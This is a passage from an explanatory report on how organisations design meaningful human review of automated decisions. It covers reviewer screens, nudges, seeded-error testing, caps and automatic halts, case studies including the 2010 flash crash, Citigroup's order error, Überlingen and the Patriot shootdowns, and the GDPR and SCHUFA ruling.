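A reviewer's first answer is of little use if it is based only on the software's inputs. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes a better screen, built for an experiment on court cases that a plaintiff can win because the defendant never responded. The screen lists each legal requirement separately, with links to the case files, and the reviewer decides whether each one is satisfied. One version also shows the AI's recommendations, with citations that the reviewer can check against the documents.

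Separate questions make it harder to approve a case on a general impression, but they take longer to answer and cover only what the designer thought to ask. The triage nurse's screen could show the dizzy man's past blood pressures and the date of his problem list, but she still has to look at him. A benefits reviewer needs the source and date of each figure, the claimant's own account and a phone number. The EDPS warns against overloading reviewers with information, so the screen should first show whatever could reverse the decision, such as two conflicting records.

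In the court experiment, participants had ten minutes per case, and the website marked any requirement they had not finished as satisfied. Researchers need some rule for unfinished work, but in a real office this one would mean approving requirements that reviewers had not had time to finish checking. It would be safer to hold the case until someone finishes it.

Colour ratings can also influence who gets a proper review. *Meaningful human involvement*, from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes a recruiting tool that rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them, even though they have the most to lose. The employer could hide the colour until the manager has read the candidate's answers.

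### Explanations and confidence figures

Explanations of automated advice help reviewers less than their popularity suggests. EDPS cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for invented patients. When the software's recommendation was wrong, an easily understood explanation made their choices less accurate. In one of the data sets in *Beyond AI advice*, skin specialists did no better when the advice was explained. *Who Does What?* cites research showing that explanations lead people to overestimate how accurate an AI's answers are.

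The form of the explanation matters. In *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly gave radiologists different kinds of AI explanation and collected 2,020 assessments. Step-by-step reasoning helped most, while a list of possible diagnoses made radiologists more likely to follow wrong advice. The second result is surprising, because doctors are used to such lists and one might expect alternatives to make them think. Perhaps a faulty step is easier to spot than a diagnosis missing from a plausible list.

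Confidence figures look somewhat more promising. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), these figures helped people follow the AI more when it was right and less when it was wrong, while visual explanations made no significant difference. People still tended to follow wrong advice. The figures also don't help if they are just as high when the software is wrong.

### A traffic light for doctors

The group behind the earlier trial of chatbot advice in Pakistan has since tested a remedy. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. All the doctors had trained in using AI and could decide whether to look at the recommendations.

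Doctors in the treatment group also saw two "nudges", cues meant to influence a choice without restricting it. One was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests. The other was a traffic light based on three AI models' average confidence in that particular recommendation. According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, the light is red if the average confidence is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if it is 100 per cent and orange in between. If ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 80 per cent, the light would be red for an average confidence of 70 per cent and orange for 95 per cent.

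The nudged doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the earlier trial, planted errors lowered scores by about 14 points. The nudges may therefore recover about half of that loss, but the comparison is rough because the trials used different versions of the chatbot.

This is the most encouraging result for any remedy described here, but the doctors saw both cues together, so it is unclear which one helped. The score covers all six cases and does not show how often a red light led a doctor to reject sound advice. The light also gives doctors other models' assessment of the recommendation, as well as reminding them to be careful. Those models may detect errors planted by a researcher more easily than errors ChatGPT makes by itself, since they may be prone to the same mistakes. One of the three was GPT-5.1, the model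 that gave the advice.

### Making the reviewer stop and think

Researchers use the term cognitive forcing for designs that make a person think before continuing. Checklists and diagnostic time-outs in medicine are early examples, and asking the person for an initial answer is another. A 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues, which made the idea prominent in AI research, found that cognitive forcing reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations, but people tended to dislike the designs that worked best.

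Later results are mixed. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks. Some first had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and the rest did neither. Identifying assumptions reduced overreliance the most without making the task feel more demanding, although participants thought considering a changed step was more helpful. Doing both brought no extra benefit and may have done harm.

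Managers should therefore not choose a prompt by asking staff which one they like. One good question is probably better than several. A question about assumptions would have suited Robodebt, which assumed that people's income was steady. But the evidence comes from writing tasks, not decisions about people. *Who Does What?* also notes that some studies found cognitive forcing made automation bias worse. If a prompt appears on every case, staff may soon click through it without thinking.

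### Choosing cases and giving the reviewer a goal

If reviewers cannot examine everything, something has to select their cases. It is risky to leave this to the software alone. EDPS points out that systems often cannot recognise when a case is beyond them, and may have no way to hand it over even when they can. Each rule for selecting cases has its own blind spot:

| Pass the case to a person when | What this finds | What it misses |
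|---|---|---|
| The software reports low confidence | Cases it has trouble classifying | Confident mistakes |
| Two records conflict | Old entries and wrong matches | Errors that both records share |
| The score is close to a cut-off | Cases where a small error changes the result | Large errors |
| The software would refuse or penalise someone | The mistakes that hurt that person most | Wrongful approvals |
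| The person affected objects | Facts that no record contains | People who cannot or do not object |
| A random draw selects it | Errors of every kind | Most individual errors |

An agency could send reviewers every refusal, every case with conflicting records, and a random sample of the rest. The screen should show which rule selected the case, so the reviewer knows where to start.

A reviewer also needs a realistic goal. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops with 12 people experienced in grading students' work. Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Most began by regrading every answer, then concluded that this was inefficient and they could not finish. They found it more workable to check a subset, such as answers with zero or full marks, unusual answers, and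 students who had narrowly failed. One participant looked for students whom the AI had wrongly failed, and had a better experience than the rest of the group.

Some participants also chose the answers that were easiest or most fun to check, which is a poor goal if those answers contain few errors. Faas and colleagues did not measure how many wrong grades each approach caught, so their workshops show which goals people find manageable but not which work best.

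Two of the four groups designed a screen with no "accept" button for individual answers, because they thought the button would draw people back into regrading everything. Leaving it out makes sense for someone supervising a large batch, but it is a bad idea where a person must approve each decision, since nobody could tell afterwards which cases the reviewer had examined.

An on-screen instruction such as "Find the people we would wrongly refuse" has little effect if managers reward something else or penalise reviewers for finding those people. EDPS describes experiments on hiring and lending in which 1,400 professionals were no more likely to follow recommendations from an AI designed to be fair than from one that was not. They tended to put their company's interests before fairness. In Poland, employment advisers could override software that sorted jobseekers into three groups, but some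 local managers discouraged or banned overrides.

### Recording a fact that has no field

Suppose the triage nurse overrides the dizzy man's level 3 and types, "Daughter holding him up. Systolic normally 160." If the software records this only as a comment, it may put him back in eleventh place when his next reading arrives. Her override must stay in force until a person changes it or until a time she has set.

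His usual blood pressure should also go into his medical record, with a date and a source, so that the software can use it on his next visit. Somebody also has to decide whether the triage form needs a new question about patients who cannot stand unaided. If this information stays in the comment box, it may be as little use as the analyst's note about the school in Minab.

Each kind of correction needs a named person who must act on it by a deadline. Once a month, that person can read the comments and count the facts that keep coming up. Language models can help sort the comments, but someone should check the result. The agency can test the whole process by entering a made-up fact in a dummy file and seeing whether it reaches the next decision.

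Reviewers can also record incorrect information. The ICO's guidance *Human review* asks organisations to keep a reviewer's mistakes out of the system's future decisions, and to be able to re-examine a reviewer's cases if they prove unreliable. The software should therefore store each new fact with its evidence and the name of the person who entered it, and should not learn a general rule from the fact until someone has checked it.

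The ICO also expects a log of overrides and the reasons for them. But if only overrides need a reason, agreeing with the automated decision becomes the quickest way to finish a case. Asking for a one-line reason in a random sample of approvals would reduce this imbalance and show whether reviewers can say what they checked.

### Planting known errors

Airports use threat image projection to test whether screeners still notice dangerous items. The method inserts pictures of fictional weapons and other threats into the X-ray images of real luggage at unpredictable moments, and the screener learns at once whether she caught or missed the item. The EDPS recommends the method for reviewers of automated decisions, both to keep them alert and to measure their performance.

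An agency can test its review step with seeded errors, which are known mistakes placed among real cases. The safest way is to copy old files, change the details that identify people and insert the kinds of errors that have caused harm before. A separate control must stop any seeded case from taking effect if the reviewer approves it. Reviewers should know that the agency runs these tests, but not when, and the first results should lead to training rather than punishment.

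Suppose the agency seeds 30 errors and its reviewers catch 18. The hit rate is 60 per cent, but with so few errors the true rate could plausibly be from about 42 to 75 per cent (a 95 per cent confidence interval). If reviewers catch 23 out of 30 the next month, the improvement could easily be chance. The agency would need more than 90 seeded errors to know the rate to within about 10 points, and about 370 to know it to within 5.

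The kind of error also matters a great deal:

| Kind of seeded error | Seeded | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible value, such as an age of 140 | 10 | 10 |
| Out-of-date record | 10 | 6 |
| Important fact missing from the file | 10 | 2 |
| Total | 30 | 18 |

The agency could raise its hit rate to 100 per cent by seeding only impossible values, so it should seed a mix that resembles real errors and report the hit rate for each kind separately. Reviewers won't be able to catch some errors of the third kind without phoning someone, so the agency may need a colleague to play the claimant.

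Seeding also takes time. If 2 per cent of the 240 cases reviewed each day are seeded, the team spends about half an hour a day on seeded cases and needs just over six working days to review 30 of them. It takes about 25 working days for each of the four reviewers to review 30. Because people look harder when errors are more common, seeding may itself raise the hit rate, and the gain may disappear when the seeding stops. Seeding may also make reviewers override more correct decisions.

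The ICO suggests a harsher test, which it calls mystery shopping. When a reviewer disagrees with the AI, the organisation gives her deliberately misleading information to see whether her input is meaningful. Unlike ordinary seeding, this tests whether she will stick to her judgement. Reviewers who are tested this way often could learn to distrust everything on their screens, so the test is better kept for occasional exercises.

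### What each figure can hide

Seeded errors can't be used to measure the false override rate, which depends on decisions the software got right. To find it, the agency can have experienced staff re-examine a random sample of cases without seeing what the software or the reviewer decided. Suppose they conclude that the software was right in 300 of these cases, and the reviewer had changed six of those decisions. The false override rate is then 2 per cent, with a plausible range of about 1 to 4. With a hit rate of 60 per cent, the break-even error rate is about 3 per cent, though unfavourable values within both ranges would raise it to about 9.

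The override rate is easier to obtain and much harder to interpret. EDPS cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in which police followed its recommendation 95 per cent of the time. The software may have been very good, or the officers may have stopped thinking about it. Suppose software gets 20 of 1,000 decisions wrong, and two reviewers each override 32:

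| | Careful reviewer | Reviewer who overrides at random |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 32 | 32 |
| Wrong decisions corrected | 12 | About 1 |
| Right decisions wrongly changed | 20 | About 31 |

A high override rate is no more reassuring. *Man and machine* (2026) reports that in the first randomised trial of a risk score for bail decisions, judges departed from its recommendations 30 per cent of the time, and that analyses of the trial found no overall effect.

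The other figures have weaknesses too:

| Figure | What it can hide | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | Seeded errors that are too easy, or many false overrides | Results for each kind of error, and the false override rate |
| False override rate | A reviewer who never overrides anything | The hit rate |
| Time per case | A file left open, or time spent rereading the same record | Which documents she opened and whom she called |
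| Override rate | Whether the overrides were right | What happened in a sample of cases |

The agency should follow up decisions that reviewers accepted as well as those they overrode. If it examines only overrides, it will miss the errors that the software made and the reviewer didn't catch. Appeals reveal some of these errors, but not the ones affecting people who don't appeal, so staff should also phone a random sample of people whose refusals reviewers accepted.

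Outcomes can also mislead. If a nurse moves a patient up the queue and early treatment prevents him from getting worse, her override may look unnecessary afterwards. Someone who did not take part in the decision should therefore judge the override by what the nurse could have known at the time as well as by what happened to the patient.

The ICO expects organisations to write down the sample size, the target accuracy and how much error they will tolerate before testing begins. Otherwise, managers may see a disappointing result and decide that it is good enough. The ICO also suggests switching to manual processing if results fall below the agreed level, which is possible only if enough people can still do the work.

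### Why a single session may not predict what happens after months

The doctors in the nudge trial worked through their six cases in one session of about 75 minutes. A red light may attract attention on the first day and very little after the thousandth case. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials in which software helped people decide, and found that only 51 dealt with the way people's behaviour changes as they use it. They divide the effect of a tool into two parts:

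overall effect = effect on first use + effect of getting used to it

Suppose the nudge improves scores by 7.6 points on first use. If that effect drops by 5 points as reviewers get used to the nudge, a gain of 2.6 points remains after some months. If it drops by 10 points, reviewers score 2.4 points lower than if they had never had the nudge. The effect can also improve over time, as when people do badly with a new tool until they learn when to trust it. If a tool is harmful only at first, people need practice before they use it on real cases. If its benefit fades, they may need refresher training or to see advice less often.

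A longer trial does not always solve the problem. Many trials show each reviewer the software's advice in a random half of her cases and compare the two halves. But what she learns in the cases with advice affects how she handles the others, so the comparison gives a biased estimate of what would happen if she always had the advice.

Wang and Baiocchi propose randomly assigning reviewers to different schedules for using the tool. Some always have it, some never do, and others start or stop using it at staggered dates. Comparing long-standing users with new ones on the same date shows the effect of getting used to the tool. Comparing people who have just lost it with people who never had it shows whether using it has changed their own skill.

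A trial with five periods needs at least ten reviewers, one for each schedule, and far more to give a precise answer. An agency with four reviewers cannot run one, but a national agency could introduce the tool in different offices at different times, in random order. A smaller organisation can at least repeat its seeded-error test after three, six and 12 months. A fall in the hit rate would show that the result from the first week no longer holds, though it wouldn't prove that habit is the cause.

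### Practice without the machine

The colonoscopy studies disagree about how much skill people lose by working with software, and Wang and Baiocchi call the evidence on skill loss nascent, so any practice schedule is partly a guess.

The form of practice that takes the least extra time is for reviewers to answer first in a random tenth of real cases and then see the software's advice. The person affected still benefits from both judgements. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, cases took ten to twelve minutes, and doctors who answered first took about a minute longer per case, a difference that could have been due to chance. For the agency's team, a tenth means 24 cases a day, or six for each reviewer. If someone later establishes the right answer and tells the reviewer, her first answers also show how accurate she is on her own.

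This does not work where the software helps continuously, as it does during a colonoscopy. A hospital can switch the software off for some examinations, but some patients may be worse off if it helps that doctor find more. Recorded examinations or a simulator avoid this risk, though they do not exercise every part of the skill. The EDPS adds that training should include examples of the software failing, because seeing failures first-hand can reduce automation bias.

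The agency should track how accurately reviewers decide cases without the software's help. A fall in accuracy may mean that reviewers are losing skill or that the cases have become harder. The agency can tell which by including practice cases of known difficulty, replaced regularly so that nobody memorises the answers. If reviewers also do worse on these, they need more practice, and the agency should not rely on them to take over if the software fails.

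## Building in delays, limits and automatic stops

Some errors do lasting damage before even the most practised reviewer can respond. In these cases, the organisation can try to delay the harm by holding actions for a set period, capping their size or rate, making them reversible, halting the system when it behaves abnormally, or letting the software grant requests but not refuse them.

### What each method costs

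A hold gives people time to object before an action takes effect, but it achieves nothing unless someone examines the case during that time. Suppose an agency's software would stop 1,000 payments a month, 100 of them wrongly, and each payment is worth A$500 a fortnight. If the agency keeps paying everyone for another fortnight, it spends A$450,000 on the 900 people who are not entitled to the money. If it finds 60 of the errors in that time, preventing each one costs A$7,500. That may be worth spending to keep someone from losing their home, but not to spare them a minor inconvenience.

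A cap limits how much damage the system can do before anyone notices:

highest safe rate = wrong actions the organisation can put right ÷ response time

If an agency could correct 500 wrong debt letters, and would need five weeks to discover and stop a fault affecting every letter, it should send at most 100 letters a week. The department running Robodebt sent 20,000 a week. Such a low cap delays the collection of genuine debts, but the agency can raise it whenever a random sample of letters is found to be correct.

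Making an action reversible usually means keeping the old arrangement ready to restore, for instance by recording a debt without passing it to a collection agency. The organisation owed the money then gets it later and may never get some of it. An action can also be reversible for the organisation but not for the person affected. If someone loses their flat because they can't pay the rent, a refund three years later doesn't get the flat back.

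An automatic halt needs a definition of abnormal behaviour. If software normally refuses 200 of 2,000 applications a day, chance alone will push the number above 240 about once in three years of working days. The agency could halt refusals once they pass 240 and have few false alarms, though real applications vary more than this calculation assumes. The halt would catch a fault that suddenly doubled refusals, but it would miss one present from the first day, as Robodebt's averaging was, because the faulty figures would look normal.

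Software that can grant applications but not refuse them will occasionally approve one wrongly, and dishonest applicants may learn which answers it accepts. Capping the sums it can grant and checking a random sample of approvals helps. Where granting is the more dangerous decision, as with a gun licence, the software should be able to refuse or pass the case to a person, but not to grant. Similarly, a military could let software remove a building from a target list but not add one.

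### The flash crash of 2010

Trading programs can move prices in less than a second, so exchanges have long experience with delays, limits and automatic stops. On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, in what is now called the flash crash. Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, reconstructed the crash in a joint report that September. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* lists that report with their earlier findings.

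At 2.32 pm in New York, a fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and then traded them rapidly among themselves. This raised trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster. A limit set as a percentage of volume allows more selling as trading increases. A fixed limit on the number of contracts sold per minute would not have had this flaw.

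Shortly before 2.45 and 28 seconds, the price fell 12.75 points in about half a second, according to Senate testimony by Duffy (2010), chairman of CME Group, which runs the futures exchange. The exchange's software then paused trading in the contract for five seconds. CME Group reported that after trading resumed, the price rose more than 40 points, or nearly 4 per cent, in three minutes.

Five seconds is too short for anyone to investigate much, so the pause more likely helped by giving traders and their programs time to place new buy orders. A single episode cannot prove that the pause caused the recovery, because prices might have risen anyway.

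Many individual shares went on falling. The New York Stock Exchange had its own rule for slowing trading in a volatile share, but not all other exchanges followed it, and orders went to those that didn't. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded at one cent at 2.47 pm, when the futures were already rising, according to CME Group's account of the day. A stop therefore has to cover every route by which the action can continue.

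The exchanges also reversed some trades. Nasdaq announced it would cancel trades at prices more than 60 per cent away from the market. This protected people who had sold for a cent, but anyone who had sold at 59 per cent below the market had to bear the loss.

### Price bands and market-wide halts today

In 2012 the SEC approved two protections that apply across exchanges, which its *Investor Bulletin* explains. One sets a price band for each share. According to the *Limit Up/Down FAQ* from Cboe, an exchange operator, the band is centred on the average price of trades over the past five minutes, and nobody may trade outside it.

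For the largest companies' shares, the band is normally 5 per cent either way, so a share that has averaged $100 can trade between $95 and $105. According to the exam guide CertFuel, trading normally pauses if the lowest offer to sell falls to $95 and stays there for 15 seconds, and the exchange first tries to reopen trading after five minutes. Most other shares above $3 have a band of 10 per cent, and cheaper shares have wider ones. The band for the largest companies doubles near the end of the day.

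The 15 seconds let a brief disturbance pass without stopping the market. But because the average moves, a share that slides steadily drags its own band down and may never trigger a pause. The other protection deals with long slides by comparing the S&P 500 with the previous day's close. Webull's *Circuit Breaker*, a broker's guide, gives the current thresholds:

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Before 3.25 pm | From 3.25 pm |
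|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 20% | Halt for the rest of the day | Halt for the rest of the day |

Four such halts took place in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). Halts also have drawbacks. People who need cash cannot sell, and some traders may sell early because they fear a halt, which can make the fall worse.

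The LULD Plan, which runs the price bands, concluded in its *LULD 2025 Annual Report* that the bands needed no recalibration. But the bands apply only during regular trading hours, and exchanges are preparing to trade for 23 hours a day. In 2026 the SEC approved separate overnight protections, which will come in two phases. During the first, the exchanges will collect data on overnight trading and use it to design the second, according to the Plan's proposal.

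EconoTimes' *NYSE plans overnight stock trading with 20% price limits* (2026) reports that the New York Stock Exchange's overnight session would run from 9 pm to 4 am. Fewer people are likely to be watching at those hours, so automatic limits matter more. They are also harder to set, because thin trading makes ordinary price jumps larger. Clancy's *Lights go up on 23/5 equities trading* (2026) reports that exchanges say they are ready but that technical problems remain possible.

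### Citigroup's 711 warnings

Price bands protect a market from a firm's mistake, but the firm can often stop the mistake earlier. On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares. The order screen had one box for the value of the basket and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units box. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the basket came to $444 billion, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in UK markets.

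The trader checked the total, but a data feed was down, so the software multiplied the 58 million units by a default price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million and carried on. A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling.

*Final Notice* (2024), from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of banks and large investment firms, reports that 65 of the warnings concerned hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. The other 646 were soft blocks, and the trader dismissed them all with one click. One of these was a warning about the size of the whole basket, but it gave no figure because of the missing data. A final window did show a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

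Here is what happened to the order, in rounded figures:

| Stage | Value |
|---|---|
| Sale the trader intended | $58 million |
| Sale the trader entered | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks on individual shares | $248 billion |
| Rejected on entering the trading system | $7 billion |
| Suspended automatically after trading began | $163 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled the rest | $1.4 billion |

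The trading program also limited the rate of selling by spreading its sales over the day. In about 14 minutes, it sold less than 1 per cent of the $189 billion it had received. Even so, an index of European shares fell by just over 4 per cent within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

The trader found the mistake by looking at a different screen, which measured the firm's overall exposure. It should have shown about $1.1 billion, but showed minus $800 million and falling. Cancelling the order took about three more minutes and several attempts. One monitoring team, which was covering for absent colleagues, did not escalate 284 alerts about large orders. A second team used software that filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, and sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled.

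Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard limit on the value of a whole basket since 2013, and by the time of the error the limit was $4 billion. The same limit in London would have rejected the entire order, whatever the trader believed. A warning works only if the trader reads it and doubts the order, and this trader had just seen the expected number.

The limit has to apply to the right quantity, though. In London, Citigroup had a hard limit of $2 billion for each stock, but the basket held 349 stocks, so in theory $698 billion could have passed. Citigroup later cut the limit to $250 million, which would still allow a basket of about $87 billion. It also added the $4 billion limit on the whole basket, which is much more useful. A mistaken order for $3.9 billion would still get through, so the firm also needs warnings for smaller errors, preferably one clear question about the order's total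 value instead of a list of hundreds of warnings.

Limits can also become outdated. In the turmoil of March 2020, Citigroup had raised the price move that would suspend trading in a share from 5 per cent to 15 per cent. Nobody reviewed the change until after the error, when the firm restored the old figure. A temporary change to a limit should therefore expire automatically unless someone renews it. The two regulators fined Citigroup about £61.6 million in total.

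### The Überlingen collision

An airliner cannot stop in flight while someone works out what is wrong. On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft had an automatic collision-avoidance system called TCAS. When two aircraft get too close, their systems exchange signals and announce opposite manoeuvres, a climb for one and a descent for the other.

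The German accident investigator gives the sequence in BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004):

| Seconds before the collision | Boeing | Tupolev |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS alert: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS alert: "traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | | The controller starts telling the crew to descend |
| 36 | TCAS: "descend, descend" | TCAS: "climb, climb", as the crew begins to descend |
| 29 | | The controller repeats the instruction |
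| 22 | TCAS: "increase descent" | |
| 13 | The crew reports its descent to the controller | |
| 8 | | TCAS: "increase climb" |

The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb, and the pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. But the controller did not know what instructions either crew had received from TCAS. He also told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was on their right, when it was on their left.

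BFU found that the rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, so it would be unfair to say the crew simply disobeyed a clear rule. BFU also blamed the air navigation company, which had for years let one controller work alone at night while the other rested.

With 36 seconds left, discussing whom to believe was itself dangerous. The BFU's report concluded that crews must follow TCAS at once and tell the controller afterwards, because checking first could leave too little time. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, likewise held that TCAS instructions take precedence over everything except fundamentals such as avoiding the ground, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*. The pilots still fly the manoeuvre but are not supposed to reconsider the decision.

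### Patriot missiles and friendly aircraft

The US Army's Patriot air-defence system shows the danger of applying that rule too widely. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises it, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and an American F-18, killing three people.

Patriot was also very successful that year against the ballistic missiles it was there to stop. Nine threatened areas under its protection, and its units engaged all nine and hit at least eight, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. One Iraqi missile type flew for only three to four minutes and another for six to seven, according to course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004), and crews had even less time because radar had to detect the missile first.

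But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions over the same period, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Even if software mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile only once in a million observations, it would make about two such mistakes in two million observations. Two of Patriot's 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft.

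The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft also performed very badly, as it had in many exercises. The crews had learned to trust the software, and poor links with other radars left them little information to check it against. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) describes how the Army had reduced crews' experience and training after the 1991 Gulf War. Hawley, a psychologist at the Army's research laboratory, had warned in 1992 about relying on the automatic mode.

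After the Tornado was shot down, commanders added a hold by having units keep their launchers on standby, so the software could not fire until someone made them ready. When radar interference created a false missile on the screen, an officer ordered the launchers made ready, intending only to prepare. The unit was still in automatic mode, so the system fired at once and hit the F-18. Ending a hold should never trigger the action by itself. A person should have to give a separate order to fire.

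Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that an Army briefing recommended operating Patriot manually. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often leave too little time to get permission from outside the unit. The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control, with new software, displays and training to support it.

### Choosing between action, stop and human decision

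If even the slowest tenth of human responses are quick enough to prevent lasting harm, a person can decide, provided that her judgement improves the decision or there is another good reason to involve her. If people are too slow, the choice depends on whether stopping is safe and how well the machine has done in tests that resemble its real work:

| Can people respond in time? | Is stopping safe? | Has the machine proved reliable in these conditions? | Choice |
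|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Either | Either | Human decision |
| No | Yes | Either | Automatic stop, after which a person decides whether to restart |
| No | No | Yes | Automatic action |
| No | No | No | Keep the system out of this setting, or change the setting |

A faulty trading program, like the one Knight Capital failed to stop in time, belongs in the second row, and TCAS belongs in the third. Patriot's row depends on its target. Automatic fire may be the only option against a ballistic missile on a known course, but if the target could be a friendly aircraft, not firing is often safer, at least until another sensor confirms the threat. Sorting targets this way is only a partial remedy because the software can misidentify them, as it did when it classed the F-18 as a missile.

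An action that nobody can undo needs much stronger evidence. Automatic action is worthwhile when:

chance the alarm is real × harm it prevents > chance it is false × harm it causes

A needless climb usually does an airliner little harm, so following TCAS makes sense even if most of its instructions are unnecessary. A mistaken missile launch is harder to undo. According to the MIT slides, failing to fire might lead to thousands of deaths, while shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten people. This helps explain why commanders accepted automatic fire, but it doesn't justify the two shootings, since better identification of friendly aircraft might have prevented them without letting any incoming missile through.

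Tests can rarely prove that a very small risk is small enough. To show with 95 per cent confidence that software mistakes friendly aircraft for missiles less than once in a million observations, the Army would need about three million observations without an error. Tests in an empty sky would provide little evidence, because the danger came from crowded airspace and radar interference.

### What delay costs the people waiting

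A hold designed to protect people can leave them without money or treatment. Suppose the agency that decides 2,000 applications a day holds every decision for five days. At any time, 10,000 people are waiting, 9,000 of them for an approval the software has already reached. If the agency holds only refusals, 1,000 people are waiting. They may include those in the greatest need, so the agency could pay them something in the meantime and accept that it won't recover all of it.

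An agency can keep paying an existing claimant during the hold, so the delay costs the agency money but the claimant loses nothing. A new applicant has no payment to continue and has to wait without one. Similarly, keeping a patient on a drug while a doctor reviews a decision to withdraw it may be harmless, but delaying the first dose may harm the patient.

Organisations also need to decide what happens if a hold expires before anyone has reviewed the case. If an insurer has three days to decide whether to approve a scan and misses the deadline, approving it by default limits the patient's wait, while refusing it would reward the insurer for employing too few reviewers. The insurer will pay for some unnecessary scans as a result. Default approval would be a poor choice for a risky operation, where an unreviewed case should go to a senior doctor instead.

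A hold would be useless to the dizzy man in the invented hospital, because he is already waiting. Blood-pressure readings every half hour would help him more, and if one was overdue, the software could keep alerting the nurse in charge until someone took it. Those readings take nurses away from other patients, so the hospital must provide more staff or accept that somebody else will wait longer.

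## What the law requires of human review

Several laws require a person to review certain automated decisions, or treat a decision differently if nobody has properly reviewed it. A reviewer's signature alone rarely satisfies these laws. British law calls what a reviewer must contribute "meaningful human involvement", and other legal systems have similar concepts.

A reviewer can contribute only if she has competence, information, time and authority, and uses them. EDPS gives examples where one of these conditions was not met. In the Basque Country, judges and police officers reportedly lacked the training to interpret a risk score for domestic violence. When an algorithm set British school grades in 2020, the exam regulator's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator used it. Police officers in Durham had the authority to depart from a reoffending score but frequently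 followed it.

Laws mention time least of all. They often set deadlines for the organisation, but these do not guarantee the reviewer a minimum amount of time. The EDPS tells organisations to give reviewers enough time, but its paper is not meant as legal interpretation.

### The GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, people can at least obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

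The article does not explain what a reviewer must do. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, has partly explained this in guidance. According to that guidance, as quoted by the ICO, the reviewer must have the authority and ability to change the decision. The reviewer should also thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything the person affected has added. This takes time, but the guidance does not set a minimum.

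The word "solely" seems to let organisations avoid the rule by having someone sign each decision, but a 2023 ruling made that riskier. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The agency told her the score and roughly how it worked, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it called trade secrets. It argued that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

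The EU's highest court, the CJEU (2023), held that a credit score can be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated probability. The German credit agency SCHUFA produced the score automatically, and the German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. That court had also pointed out a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had not made the decision, and the bank could not because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

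The score may therefore be the decision that matters in law even when a bank employee takes the final step. But the court did not define "strongly" as a percentage, and Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, emphasises that the result rested on a finding of fact about how banks behaved. It is also less certain how the ruling applies when one agency both produces a score and acts on it. Such an agency would be wise to record how often its staff depart from an unfavourable score, and why.

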